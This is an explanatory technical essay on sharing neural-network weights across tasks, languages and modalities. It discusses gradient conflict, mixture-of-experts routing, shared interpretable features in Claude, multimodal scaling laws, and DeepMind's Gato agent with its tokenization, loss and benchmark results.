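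They also propose that the special methods can seem to work because they reduce overfitting. On a test with 40 attributes of faces, training on the plain sum of the task losses, with no precautions against overfitting, quickly brought the training loss on every task close to its minimum. That should not have happened if conflicting gradients had been blocking progress. The network instead had trouble with new images, and ordinary precautions against overfitting dealt with that.

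Conflicts also seem to be rare in larger language models. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model on six languages, including English, Hindi and Arabic. The cosine between two languages' gradients seldom fell below −0.1, and PCGrad performed about as well as simply summing the gradients. A cosine near zero means that a training step for one language neither helps nor hurts another much.

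The languages can still compete, because a training step spent on Hindi is not available for English. Li and colleagues adjusted each task's share of the batch during training, which raised average accuracy by 7.1% compared with equal shares in a billion-parameter model of English and Hindi. So the shares still matter even when there is no conflict to remove, and fixed shares may not always be best.

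### Sharing only part of the network

If tasks compete for weights, a designer can also give each task some weights of its own. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added after the main training, while the network's original weights stay fixed. LoRA, a common version, corrects each large table of weights by adding the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and thin tables whose narrow side is 32 (the rank), the adapter has about 262,000 weights, 1.6% as many as the original table.

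If every language has its own adapter, training on Hindi can't damage Marathi, because the weights they share don't change. For the same reason, Marathi gains nothing from the new Hindi data. A rare language still benefits from whatever the original network learned from other languages, but its adapter can learn only from that language's few sentences.

Language-specific layers separate the languages earlier, during the main training. In a review of earlier work, Alastruey and colleagues note that layers for one language or a group of languages can improve translation by reducing interference. Layers for a single language are easy to train when it has plenty of data. Belarusian, with 4,500 sentence pairs in the TED talks, probably has too little, so a layer shared by several related languages seems a better choice for it.

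In a mixture of experts, the design of Meta's 200-language translator, training determines how the network is divided among languages. A rare language can use the same experts as English if the router, which picks the experts, sends its tokens to them. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, checked whether this happens in four language models. They ran English sentences and their translations through each model and compared how the router spread its choices among the experts.

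Routing differed most between languages in the first and last layers and least in the middle ones. The more closely a language's routing matched English routing in the middle layers, the more accurately the model answered questions about texts in that language. The correlation between routing difference and accuracy was −0.80 or stronger in one model and between −0.40 and −0.60 in the weakest case. For Bambara, a West African language in which the models performed very poorly, routing differed greatly from English routing in every layer.

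That could mean that the model does badly in rare languages because the router doesn't send them to the shared experts, or that the router sends them elsewhere because the model already processes them poorly. To test this, Bandarkar and colleagues identified middle-layer experts that are especially active on English mathematics problems and made the router favor them for mathematics problems in other languages. Average accuracy outside English rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5 and from 68.9% to 71.5% in GPT-OSS-20B.

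So routing seems to be a small part of the cause. Qwen3's score on Bengali, Swahili and Telugu rose from 62.7% to 64.5%, still far below its 95.2% in English. The researchers also tuned the method for each model, and slightly different choices of layer made performance worse, so some of the gain may come from the search for good settings. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also improved performance by steering routing in the middle layers, this time toward the experts used by the dominant language in the same family.

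### Does Arabic help Hebrew?

If related languages share parts of a model, training on one should help the others more than it helps unrelated languages. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They used LoRA adapters to fine-tune seven language models, three of them mixtures of experts, on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects. They then tested the models on three other Semitic languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated ones (Japanese, Korean and French).

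In a separate test, they gave the original models no Arabic training but let them write out their reasoning before answering. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the four largest models:

| Model | Arabic training, Semitic | Arabic training, other | Reasoning, Semitic | Reasoning, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +35.7 | +31.3 | +45.3 | +36.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +30.7 | +13.3 | +31.0 | +14.7 |
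| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.7 | +1.0 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.7 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

(All but Qwen3-32B are mixtures of experts.)

Arabic training helped the Semitic languages more than the others, but the Semitic languages had started lower and had more room to improve. After adjusting for this, Haj Ahmed and colleagues found that the Semitic languages gained about 8 points less than the others. The adjustment is rather crude, because it assumes a straight-line relationship even though accuracy can't exceed 100%. The comparison with reasoning is more convincing, because reasoning can't have taught the model any Arabic, yet in GPT-OSS-20B it produced almost the same gains as Arabic training, including the larger gain for Semitic languages.

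The most likely explanation is that the GPT-OSS models could already read these languages but were bad at giving an immediate one-digit answer. Training on Arabic taught them the format, which is useful in any language. This is also transfer, but of a skill that doesn't depend on how languages are related. With only 100 questions per language, the test could have missed a small benefit from relatedness. The researchers did not examine routing, so we can't tell whether Hebrew and Arabic use the same experts.

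### Common features inside Claude

Looking inside models gives more direct evidence for shared features. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the same sentence, which asks for the opposite of "small", in English, French and Chinese. The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, patterns that each tend to appear with a recognizable concept, and traced which features led to the answer.

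Mostly the same features were active in all three languages. Some represented smallness and others the idea of an opposite, and together they activated features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language and turned "large" into the right word. Of 27 features the researchers had classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions, though only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

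To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers suppressed the features for "opposite" and put in features for "synonym" taken from an English sentence. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in French and Chinese as well. Replacing the features for smallness with those for heat made the model give the opposite of "hot", and swapping the language features changed the language of the answer. The swap from opposites to synonyms worked only when the researchers made the new features several times stronger than normal, so these features are probably not the whole mechanism.

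Anthropic also measured feature sharing on paragraphs about many topics, using English originals with French and Chinese translations. For each pair of languages, the researchers divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. Overlap was highest in the middle layers, which agrees with the routing results. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French, which use a different script. Anthropic reports that the proportion of shared features in Haiku is more than twice that in the smaller model.

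This could help explain why larger models show less interference. If English and Chinese use the same features for meaning, the network needn't store those features twice. But with only two models, it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to size, and a model that is simply better at Chinese would also show more overlap.

The sharing is uneven. The features for largeness were connected more directly to the English word than to its French or Chinese equivalents, which relied more on language-specific features. English seems to be the default output, which may be another reason models read rare languages better than they write them.

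### From shared features to transfer

The swaps show that Claude's French answer depends on features its English answer also uses, but not that French benefited from the English training data. Testing that would require retraining the model without the English text, keeping the French text unchanged, and comparing the two models' French.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes models trained on different proportions of English and other languages. Shared internal circuits appeared even when no language dominated the data, so they don't depend on a large amount of English. But a network that shares features can still do worse than a specialist if it has too few weights for everything else it has to learn.

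Finding the same feature in several languages does not show that the model uses it in all of them. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) finds 22 features in Google's Gemma 2 and 22 in Gemma 3 that recur when the models translate between different languages. It then intervenes on features to test whether they help start a translation when the instruction, source and output languages change.

Languages in one network may share grammar more selectively than meaning. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses interventions to test whether a mechanism for sentence structure found in one language also works in another. It finds that these mechanisms are organized by language type, that is, by how similar the languages are in grammatical structure. A rare language with unusual grammar might therefore benefit less from a model's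 mechanisms for sentence structure than from its general concepts.

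## Can text, images and sound share one set of weights?

Languages differ in script and grammar, but text in any of them is a sequence of words, often about the same things. A photograph is a grid of pixels and a sound recording is a waveform, so it is less obvious that weights that work for text could also work for images and sound.

### Eight tasks in 2017

Google researchers made an early broad attempt with MultiModel (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, *One Model To Learn Them All*, 2017). It handled eight tasks, counting each translation direction separately: classifying photographs, captioning images, transcribing speech, parsing English sentences, and translating English to and from German and French. A small input network for each modality, or kind of data, converted pixels, sound or text into vectors of a common form. A large shared body, which included attention and a mixture of experts,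 then did most of the computation.

The researchers also trained the same design on single tasks. These are the accuracies they published (for all tasks but the first, the share of output tokens that were correct):

| Task | Trained alone | Trained with the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 67% | 66% |
| Translating English to German | 71% | 72% |
| Transcribing speech | 23% | 41% |
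| Parsing | 97% | 98% |

Speech gained the most, though 41% is still poor. Parsing had the least data, and its per-token accuracy rose by less than a point, but the share of sentences parsed entirely correctly rose from 11.7% to 14.5%. Training on just parsing and ImageNet raised that share to 12.7%.

It is unclear why training on photographs would help a network with English grammar. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that some computations are useful for both. The photographs might also have helped only by keeping the network from overfitting a small set of sentences. Shuffling the ImageNet labels, as Caruana did with the side tasks in the road experiment, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The joint network also had 240 experts, while the single-task networks had only 60, so some of the gain may come from size.

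MultiModel performed far worse than the specialist models of its time. The right label was among its top five guesses for 86% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 95% for the best specialist. It scored 21.2 BLEU from English to German and 30.5 from English to French, compared with 26.0 and 40.5 for specialists. The cause was probably a weaker or less well tuned design rather than the shared weights, because the single-task versions did about as badly on photographs and English-to-German translation.

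### Getting images and sound into a transformer

Later networks mostly use a transformer as the shared body, and there are two common ways to feed it images or sound.

One way to share weights across text, images and sound is to turn all three into discrete tokens. For an image, a separate network compresses each small square into a vector and replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a learned list. The entry's number becomes the token. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an image becomes 1,024 tokens from a list of 8,192, and a second of speech becomes 50 tokens from a list of 2,000. With these tokens, the transformer can produce images and speech as well as read them, but rounding to the nearest entry loses detail.

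*TMT* (2024) treats speech, images and text as three languages to translate between. One network trained on all six directions beat six single-task networks on nearly everything. The exception was generating images from text, where the difference was marginal. The joint network did this even though it had far fewer training steps per task, since every network trained for 300,000 steps in total.

The other way is to keep the numbers continuous. An image of 224 by 224 pixels divides into 256 patches of 14 by 14. With three color values per pixel, each patch is a list of 588 numbers, which a learned table of weights converts into a vector of the same length as a word's. Many systems first pass the patches through a vision encoder, a separate network that handles only images. Continuous patches keep more detail, but the network can't assign a probability to every possible patch, so the usual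 next-token loss doesn't work for them. Some networks therefore read images but write only text. Others generate images by diffusion, which trains the network to remove noise added to an image.

Designers also have to decide when to combine the modalities. They can train a model on all of them from the start, in which case it is called "native", or attach a vision encoder to an already trained language model and continue training.

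### Competition and synergy

Aghajanyan and colleagues trained over 250 fully shared transformers to find out when two modalities help each other. They counted seven modalities, including computer code and written descriptions of molecules. For a pair of modalities that each supply half of the training tokens, they fitted the average loss as

$$L=L_{\text{specialists}}-S+\left(\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}\right)$$

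$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the total number of tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each pair of modalities. $L_{\text{specialists}}$ is the average loss of two specialists, each as large as the shared network. $S$ is the largest possible reduction in loss from training the two modalities together. The terms in brackets are the loss that sharing adds, which shrinks as the network and the data grow. The shared network does worse than the specialists when this added loss is larger than $S$ (competition) and better when it is smaller (synergy).

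For speech and text, the formula predicted that the point where competition and synergy balance would take the least compute to reach with 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. To test this, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained networks of 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters, and the largest reached synergy. Synergy is a demanding standard because the two specialists used for comparison together had twice as many parameters.

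With more data, a network somewhat smaller than 28 billion parameters could also reach the balance. The successful prediction doesn't show that every pair of modalities gets there, because only the speech and text crossing was tested directly. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the formula treats synergy as a constant. The penalty for sharing shrinks toward zero, so under the formula any pair with a positive $S$ must cross over at some size. The formula also describes an average, which can improve while one of the two modalities gets worse.

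Competition between modalities may show up as pauses in learning during training. In one 2.7-billion-parameter run on speech and text, the loss on speech stopped improving for about 15,000 steps, although average loss curves fell smoothly. Larger networks had fewer such pauses, which fits the idea that a small network has too little capacity to improve at everything at once.

### From scratch, or from a finished language model?

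Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, compared ways of building a network that takes in text and images and produces text. They trained 457 models, mostly with 300 million to 4 billion parameters. In their "early fusion" models, image patches went almost directly into the shared transformer. In their "late fusion" models, a vision encoder processed the patches first. They trained both kinds from scratch.

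Early fusion and late fusion reached nearly the same loss for the same amount of compute. Early fusion was slightly better in small models, used less memory and trained faster. After further training on questions about images, models of about 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% with early fusion and 46.8% with late fusion, so the separate encoder used in late fusion didn't seem necessary. Shukor and colleagues compared shared models only with one another, not with specialists, so their results don't show whether images and text help each other.

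They also tried starting from a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. A native model caught up with it on image captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed data, but needed up to a trillion to do so on text and on documents that mix text with pictures. As with multilingual models, the better choice depends on whether a trained language model is already available.

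A language model already trained on text may learn to process images less well than a network trained on both from the start. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and Oxford, trained networks on a trillion tokens each and varied how many text-only tokens came first. The later images were introduced, the worse the networks did with them. But a later start also meant training on fewer images, so this test alone is weak evidence that the delay itself was the cause.

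A larger test fixed that problem. Two networks with 13.5 billion parameters each trained on 2 trillion tokens, and both saw the same number of image tokens. One had images from the start, and the other only after 60% of training. The early starter scored 41.4% on questions about images and 52.9% on text benchmarks, compared with 40.7% and 51.8% for the late starter. The late starter did slightly better on one of the two tests of generating images from a prompt. These differences are small and come from single runs, but waiting didn't help even with text. Smaller networks that had trained longer on text alone also attended less to image tokens, which the paper calls "vision laziness".

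*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reached a different conclusion from Shukor and colleagues about encoders. Its networks without an encoder did worse on questions about images. When training began from a finished language model, the best choices included an encoder that started from random weights. An encoder already trained on captioned images did worse, mostly at reading text and charts. A possible explanation, according to the paper, is that the new encoder can adapt to the language model from the first training step, while the pretrained encoder's features need reshaping.

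### Do images make a network worse at text?

Many companies would accept slightly worse image reading to have a single model, but not worse code. Several recent experiments test for such a decline using perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. Lower is better, and a network that always split its probability evenly among 16 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 16.

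In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch on 520 billion tokens of text, either alone or with about as many tokens of other data. On web text similar to the training text, adding silent video gave slightly lower perplexity than text alone, while adding images with captions gave the highest perplexity of all the mixtures. On a second, less familiar collection of text, every mixture gave slightly higher perplexity than text alone.

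The captions may be causing the damage. They are shorter and more repetitive than ordinary web pages, so a network that trains on them adapts to a different kind of text. Tong and colleagues compared three sources of captions, and the ones least like web pages tended to hurt most, though three is a small sample.

Two later papers support this explanation by removing the images and keeping the text. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares pairs of networks that differed only in whether the images were blanked out during training. The loss on text and the average score over 15 text benchmarks hardly changed. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) studies very small networks trained on little data, and also traces much of the decline in language performance to changes in the language data and how training presents it. In one comparison, adding images raised a grammar score by 1.85 points, but the uncertainty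 interval ran from −1.67 to +5.37, so the true effect could be zero.

Images themselves may still make a model slightly worse at predicting text. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, adding ordinary photographs, mainly without captions, raised text perplexity by 0.075. That increase is about half a percent or less, since even the paper's longer runs had perplexities of around 16.

The best-known test at a commercial scale is in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The team compared three base models of the same size, with 30 billion parameters of which each token uses 3 billion. One trained on text, one on text and vision, and the "omni" one also on sound. The successor's report, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), compares a finished omni model with its text-only counterpart. Averaging the published scores gives:

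| Comparison | Without the extra modalities | Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 13 text benchmarks | 70.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3, 12 image and video benchmarks | 75.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 12 text benchmarks | 75.9 | 74.7 |

The first omni model beat the text model on seven text benchmarks, tied on one and lost on five, each by less than a point. Its largest gain, 4.3 points on a coding test, raises its average. The Qwen Team interprets these results as parity and reports no measurable gain in language ability from adding sound or images, which seems right.

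The controls are a little unclear. The report says that the models had identical data for each modality they shared and exactly matched compute. These can't both be true of the training totals, because the omni model also had other kinds of data to process. If its text training matched the text model's, the extra modalities required additional compute, though the result would still rule out serious interference.

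In the newer comparison, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored lower than the text model on ten of the twelve text benchmarks, by five points on one long-document test and by less than three on the others. Its report calls this "on par". Both are finished models whose later training also differed, so sharing weights may not have caused the gap. Still, a buyer who only needs text has a slight reason to prefer the text model.

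Companies can therefore add images and sound with little loss in text performance, at least in networks of this size. However, none of these networks uses exactly the same weights for text, images and sound. Qwen3-Omni has separate encoders for images and sound, and its shared part is a mixture of experts.

### Giving each modality some weights of its own

A common compromise is to share a transformer's attention but give text and images separate feed-forward networks (the small networks that follow attention in each layer). Each token passes through only one of them, so the model needs more storage but no more computation.

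When Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate feed-forward networks, text perplexity fell from 15.93 to 15.13 and the images improved slightly. But this version, their standard one, has 2.3 billion parameters, while the fully shared version has 1.5 billion. The added capacity would be expected to bring some improvement even if text and images didn't interfere with each other.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* has a more revealing experiment, because it compares each design with networks trained on one modality. To measure the effect on text, the researchers added images of a single solid color. To measure the effect on images, they added text made of repeated letters. Negative numbers mean that the combined network did better than the specialist:

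| Parts with a separate copy for each modality | Change in text perplexity | Change in image loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward networks | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Feed-forward networks and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| These and the final normalization | about 0 | about 0 |

Both modalities did worse when they shared all the weights and better when they shared only some. The paper describes the harm as competition for capacity, which seems doubtful here because a network should need very little capacity for plain colored squares. It seems more likely that text and images require conflicting updates to the same feed-forward weights.

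The gains are just as odd. A plain blue square contains nothing about language, so knowledge from the images can't explain the improvement on text. MultiModel's better parsing after training on photographs may have been a similar effect. The researchers ran every experiment with only one random seed, so this one is worth repeating.

Some competition remained with realistic data, even with separate feed-forward networks. The models whose perplexity worsened by 0.075 when trained with real photographs already had them.

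Giving images more weights of their own isn't always better. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, giving images their own copies of the first eight layers worked about as well as using a vision encoder. Copying the later layers too resulted in 3.5 times as many vision-only weights and made the results worse. The early layers presumably turn pixels into vectors that resemble those for words, and the shared weights can then process them.

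In a mixture of experts, the split between modalities can be learned in training. Shukor and colleagues found that a learned choice of experts beat a fixed rule that sent image tokens to one expert and text tokens to another. The learned experts still specialized in one modality, mostly in the first and last layers, with more sharing in the middle. Multilingual models show much the same pattern across languages. Tong and colleagues found that a mixture of experts cut text perplexity from 15.06 to 12.49 with the same computing per token, though the model had 13.5 billion parameters in total. More of its experts specialized in text than in images.

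That uneven split may reflect a real difference between the modalities. Tong and colleagues estimated the best balance between network size and data for each, and found that image data should grow faster than text data as compute increases. If a network with 1 billion parameters has the right mix, one with 100 billion would need a ratio of image to text data about 14 times as high. No single size of fully shared network can suit both modalities, but a mixture of experts reduces the difference because text then needs more data as well.

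With a mixture of experts, the shared network was slightly worse at text than a text-only one trained with the same compute (a perplexity of 12.3 against 12.0). Without a mixture of experts, it was slightly better (13.3 against 13.6). In both cases the shared network was close to the text-only one at a much smaller size than the 28 billion parameters Aghajanyan and colleagues needed. The two results don't contradict each other, because Aghajanyan and colleagues included sound in their data and reserved no weights for a modality.

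### What images gain from text

Training on text helps a network with images more than training on images helps it with text. Tong and colleagues trained one network on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion such tokens plus 80 billion of text, video or captioned images. All the mixed networks did better than the first.

Text predictably helps with questions about images, since those questions also test language. Generating images without a prompt is a cleaner test, and in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, adding text to the training data helped there too. The paper suggests that language captures some of the structure of the world. However, text made of repeated letters helped the images more than real text did, which is evidence against that being the main explanation.

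The same paper tests whether a network can use a concept in one task after learning it only in another. The researchers rendered about a million scenes of simple objects and removed one concept from one kind of training. For example, they trained a network to answer questions about yellow objects but never to draw them. It failed to draw yellow objects when asked, just like a network that had never seen yellow. Shapes didn't transfer to drawing either, and colors and shapes learned only through drawing didn't transfer to answering questions.

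Spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects partly carried over, but mainly from answering questions to drawing. Even where transfer failed, a network trained to draw a color or shape learned to answer questions about it faster during fine-tuning than one that had not been trained on it at all. Sharing weights here more often sped up later learning of an unseen combination than it let the network handle that combination without further training.

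Earlier researchers had tested whether training on text alone gives such a head start on tasks unrelated to language. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Grover and colleagues (2021) froze nearly all the weights of the language model GPT-2 and trained the rest to classify images and proteins. It did about as well as a transformer with all its weights trained on each task. Rothermel and colleagues found the same year that this result was partly due to poorly tuned training settings. With better settings, text pretraining still matched or beat starting from scratch, but only if all the weights could change.

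Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) reported that pretraining on Wikipedia made a transformer learn Atari games and simulated robot control faster. Takagi (2022) found that pretraining on text helped with simulated control while pretraining on images did badly, and that the text-trained network learned well even without access to earlier steps of the task. The benefit of text probably didn't come from knowledge about robots. All of these networks were also fine-tuned separately for each task, so they became specialists despite sharing a starting point.

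## How does Gato handle text, images, games and a robot arm with one network?

Gato, which DeepMind introduced in May 2022, brought games and robots into the same network as text and images. MultiModel had combined photographs, speech and translation five years earlier, but it did not choose actions. An agent's actions change what it sees next, and their form varies between agents. An Atari player picks one of up to 18 joystick and button combinations, while a robot arm needs several continuous numbers at once. Reed and colleagues turned all of this data into sequences of tokens and trained an ordinary transformer to continue them.

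### Turning everything into tokens

Gato's tokenizer splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999. Button presses are already whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and they keep their values as tokens. Token 5 can therefore mean either a piece of a word or a button press, and the network has to use the surrounding tokens to distinguish the two.

Continuous values, such as the torque on a joint, need rounding. Gato's motor commands all lie between −1 and 1. Reed and colleagues divided that range into 1,024 bins of equal width, numbered from 0, and shifted the bin numbers past the end of the text vocabulary:

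$$\text{token}=32{,}000+\left\lfloor\frac{x+1}{2}\times 1{,}024\right\rfloor$$

For a motor command of 0.5, the fraction is 0.75, which gives bin 768 and token 32,768. Reversing these steps turns an output token back into a command. Each bin is about 0.002 wide, so rounding loses very little precision.

Sensor readings can fall far outside this range, so a logarithmic formula squeezes them into it first:

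$$F(x)=\mathrm{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\ln(100\,|x|+1)}{\ln(100\times 256+1)}$$

This reserves most of the bins for small readings. A reading that rises from 0 to 1 crosses 232 bins, while one that rises from 10 to 11 crosses only 5.

Gato splits each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order, and a small image network converts each patch into a continuous vector. Gato can therefore take images as input but can't produce them.

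Each timestep of a game or robot recording then becomes a sequence of observation tokens, a separator and action tokens, followed by the next timestep. Gato can attend to only 1,024 tokens at a time, so these sequences quickly fill its context. In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) describe JAT, an openly released agent modeled on Gato that compresses each observation into a single vector. JAT can attend to 256 timesteps, which they put at 19 times as many as Gato can for Atari. By that count, Gato can attend to only about the last 13 timesteps of an Atari game.

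Gato needs one token for every number in a motor command. GEA, an Apple agent described in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024), compresses a whole command, for any of its robot bodies, into two tokens from learned lists, with the second correcting the error left by the first. The paper cites earlier evidence that learned tokens work better than equal bins, but the simpler method has remained in use. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) lists the later robot models RT-2 and OpenVLA alongside Gato as networks that output discretized commands.

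### A loss for text and actions only

Gato's loss is the usual one for predicting the next token, with one addition, a mask $m$:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{b}\sum_{l} m(b,l)\,\ln p_\theta\!\left(s_l^{(b)}\mid s_1^{(b)},\dots,s_{l-1}^{(b)}\right)$$

$s_l^{(b)}$ is token $l$ of sequence $b$ in the batch, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The mask is 1 if the token is text or a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. If a timestep has 20 image patches, 7 joint readings, a separator and 4 action tokens, only the 4 action tokens count toward the loss. The patches still affect training because the network uses them to predict the actions, but it isn't trained to predict the next image.

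Gato might have learned more about how its environments work if it had been trained to predict observations. Reed and colleagues left that question open, and Gallouédec and colleagues tested it on six tasks with networks that used JAT's design. Without observation prediction, the average score was 94.5% of the expert's. Giving observations a weight of 0.005 in the loss raised it to 99.1%, while a weight of 0.5 seemed to interfere with learning. Six tasks is a small sample, but masking observations out of the loss may have hurt Gato's performance.

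Gato's loss does not include reward. The network learns to produce the action that came next in the recording, whether or not that action was good. Researchers call this behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning.

### Running the network as a policy

Reed and colleagues started a quarter of the training sequences with a prompt taken from a recording of the same agent doing the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of an episode, where the goal, such as a stack of blocks, is often visible. This taught the network to infer what to do from a recording.

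At test time, the prompt is the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration. The program adds the first observation, and Gato generates an action one token at a time, up to the number the task requires. The program decodes these tokens and sends the action to the game or robot, which returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats. The demonstration soon slides out of the 1,024-token window, although Gato also keeps some stored results from earlier tokens. From then on, Gato has to identify the task from its own recent observations and actions.

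The prompt may matter less than one would expect. JAT doesn't use one, and Gallouédec and colleagues found that it could usually identify the task from the observations. Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, may be an exception. Its tasks share the same kinds of observation and action, and JAT failed completely at a few of them, including basketball, perhaps because it couldn't identify the task.

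Gato's robot arm needs a command every 0.05 seconds, whereas a game simulator can be paused until the next action is ready. To speed up the network, Reed and colleagues cut the context to a single timestep and had it produce all the tokens of an action at once, but it still exceeded the limit by about 0.01 seconds.

### What Gato trained on

| Data | Tasks | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|
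| Atari games | 79 | 19.5% |
| Control Suite (simulated bodies) | 110 | 17.8% |
| DM Lab (3D mazes and similar levels) | 254 | 9.4% |
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 9.1% |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 9.0% |
| Modular RL (simulated walking bodies) | 38 | 8.2% |
| Procgen (games with generated levels) | 16 | 5.3% |
| Other control, including a real robot arm | 8 | 7.0% |
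| Text and images | 8 | 14.7% |

Control data makes up 85.3% of the samples, and vision and language data makes up the other 14.7%. The total of 604 tasks somewhat overstates the variety. The 110 Control Suite tasks are about 30 tasks in up to four versions each, where some versions use images instead of joint readings and some change the size of the body. Each of the eight text and image datasets counts as one task, even though one is a huge collection of web pages and books.

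The network has 24 layers and 1.18 billion parameters. It trained for a million steps on batches of 512 sequences, or about 524 billion tokens in total, which took four days on 256 of Google's TPU chips. The recordings of the 51 main Atari games contain only 1.26 billion tokens but made up 9.5% of the samples, so training repeated them about 40 times. It covered only about a quarter of the DM Lab data.

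### The ceiling set by the recordings

Most of the recordings came from specialist agents. For Atari, Reed and colleagues trained a separate agent on each game and recorded its play as it learned. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the score. For BabyAI, they recorded a hand-written program that can see the whole grid. In some environments, they kept only episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert's level, meaning the best average score that the recorded agent sustained.

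So Gato didn't discover how to play any of these games. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) says that imitators typically can't outperform their demonstrator, because they either copy its actions or infer a goal that makes those actions look close to perfect. Still, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) points out that training by imitation is usually faster and takes fewer resources than reinforcement learning, and that the resulting network may run faster than the expert it copies.

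Models can sometimes exceed this ceiling. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer, trained on records of chess games, that could sometimes outplay every player in the data when it strongly favored the moves to which it assigned the highest probability. If players make different mistakes, choosing the move most of them would make can produce better play than any one player's. Gato's recordings of each Atari game come from a single agent, so there is less disagreement to average out.

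Imitators tend to perform worse than the expert they copy. A small mistake puts the agent in a situation the expert never encountered, where another mistake is more likely. Even if one mistake didn't make others more likely, an agent that errs on 1% of steps would complete 200 steps without a mistake only about 13% of the time. Szot and colleagues note that successful demonstrations rarely show how to recover from mistakes. After imitation training, they let GEA practice in three of its environments, a step that Gato's training didn't include. GEA's success at picking up objects in simulated houses rose from 60.5% to 82.5%, and its average on the tasks it hadn't practiced hardly changed.

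### Results on trained tasks

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated task and scored it from 0% for random play to 100% for the expert's performance. It scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks. They report this as a share of all 604 tasks, although the text and image datasets have no expert score. Gato's average scores vary widely by domain. JAT has less than a sixth of Gato's parameters. GEA has 7 billion parameters and started from a network already trained on text and images.

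| Domain | JAT | Gato | GEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 86.2% | 93.2% | 91.1% |
| Meta-World | 62.8% | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| Control Suite | not trained | 63.6% | not trained |
| Atari | 31.1% | 30.9% | 32.7% |

These comparisons are rough, because the agents had different experts and some of the tasks differ. An imitator also earns a higher percentage of its expert's score when the expert is weak. JAT's expert at the Atari game Asterix scored about 3,700 points, while one of the best specialist agents has scored 999,000. Gallouédec and colleagues urge great caution in comparing JAT's percentages with Gato's.

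Gato's 30.9% on Atari is relative to expert scores, and many of those experts play far better than people do, so a low percentage can still be good play by human standards. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of the 51 main games, and scored more than twice the human average on 11 of them.

In the published conversations, Gato's replies are often relevant but superficial or wrong. For example, it names Marseille as the capital of France. Text-only data made up 6.7% of its training samples, or about 35 billion tokens, while GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion. Gato also had less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. The published tests don't show whether training on games made Gato's language worse, because they don't include a language model of the same size trained only on Gato's share of text.

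### Twenty-three games against forty-four

Reed and colleagues trained an Atari specialist with the same design and 1.18 billion parameters as Gato, but only on the 51 main games. It beat the average human on 44 of them, compared with Gato's 23. On the other seven, the agents whose recorded play it learned from were also below the human average, so by this measure the specialist did as well as an imitator could be expected to.

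Gato's imitation loss therefore can't explain the difference, because the specialist reaches 44 games with the same method and design. Something about the broader training kept Gato from reaching that number. For someone who only wants to play Atari, the specialist is the better network of this size.

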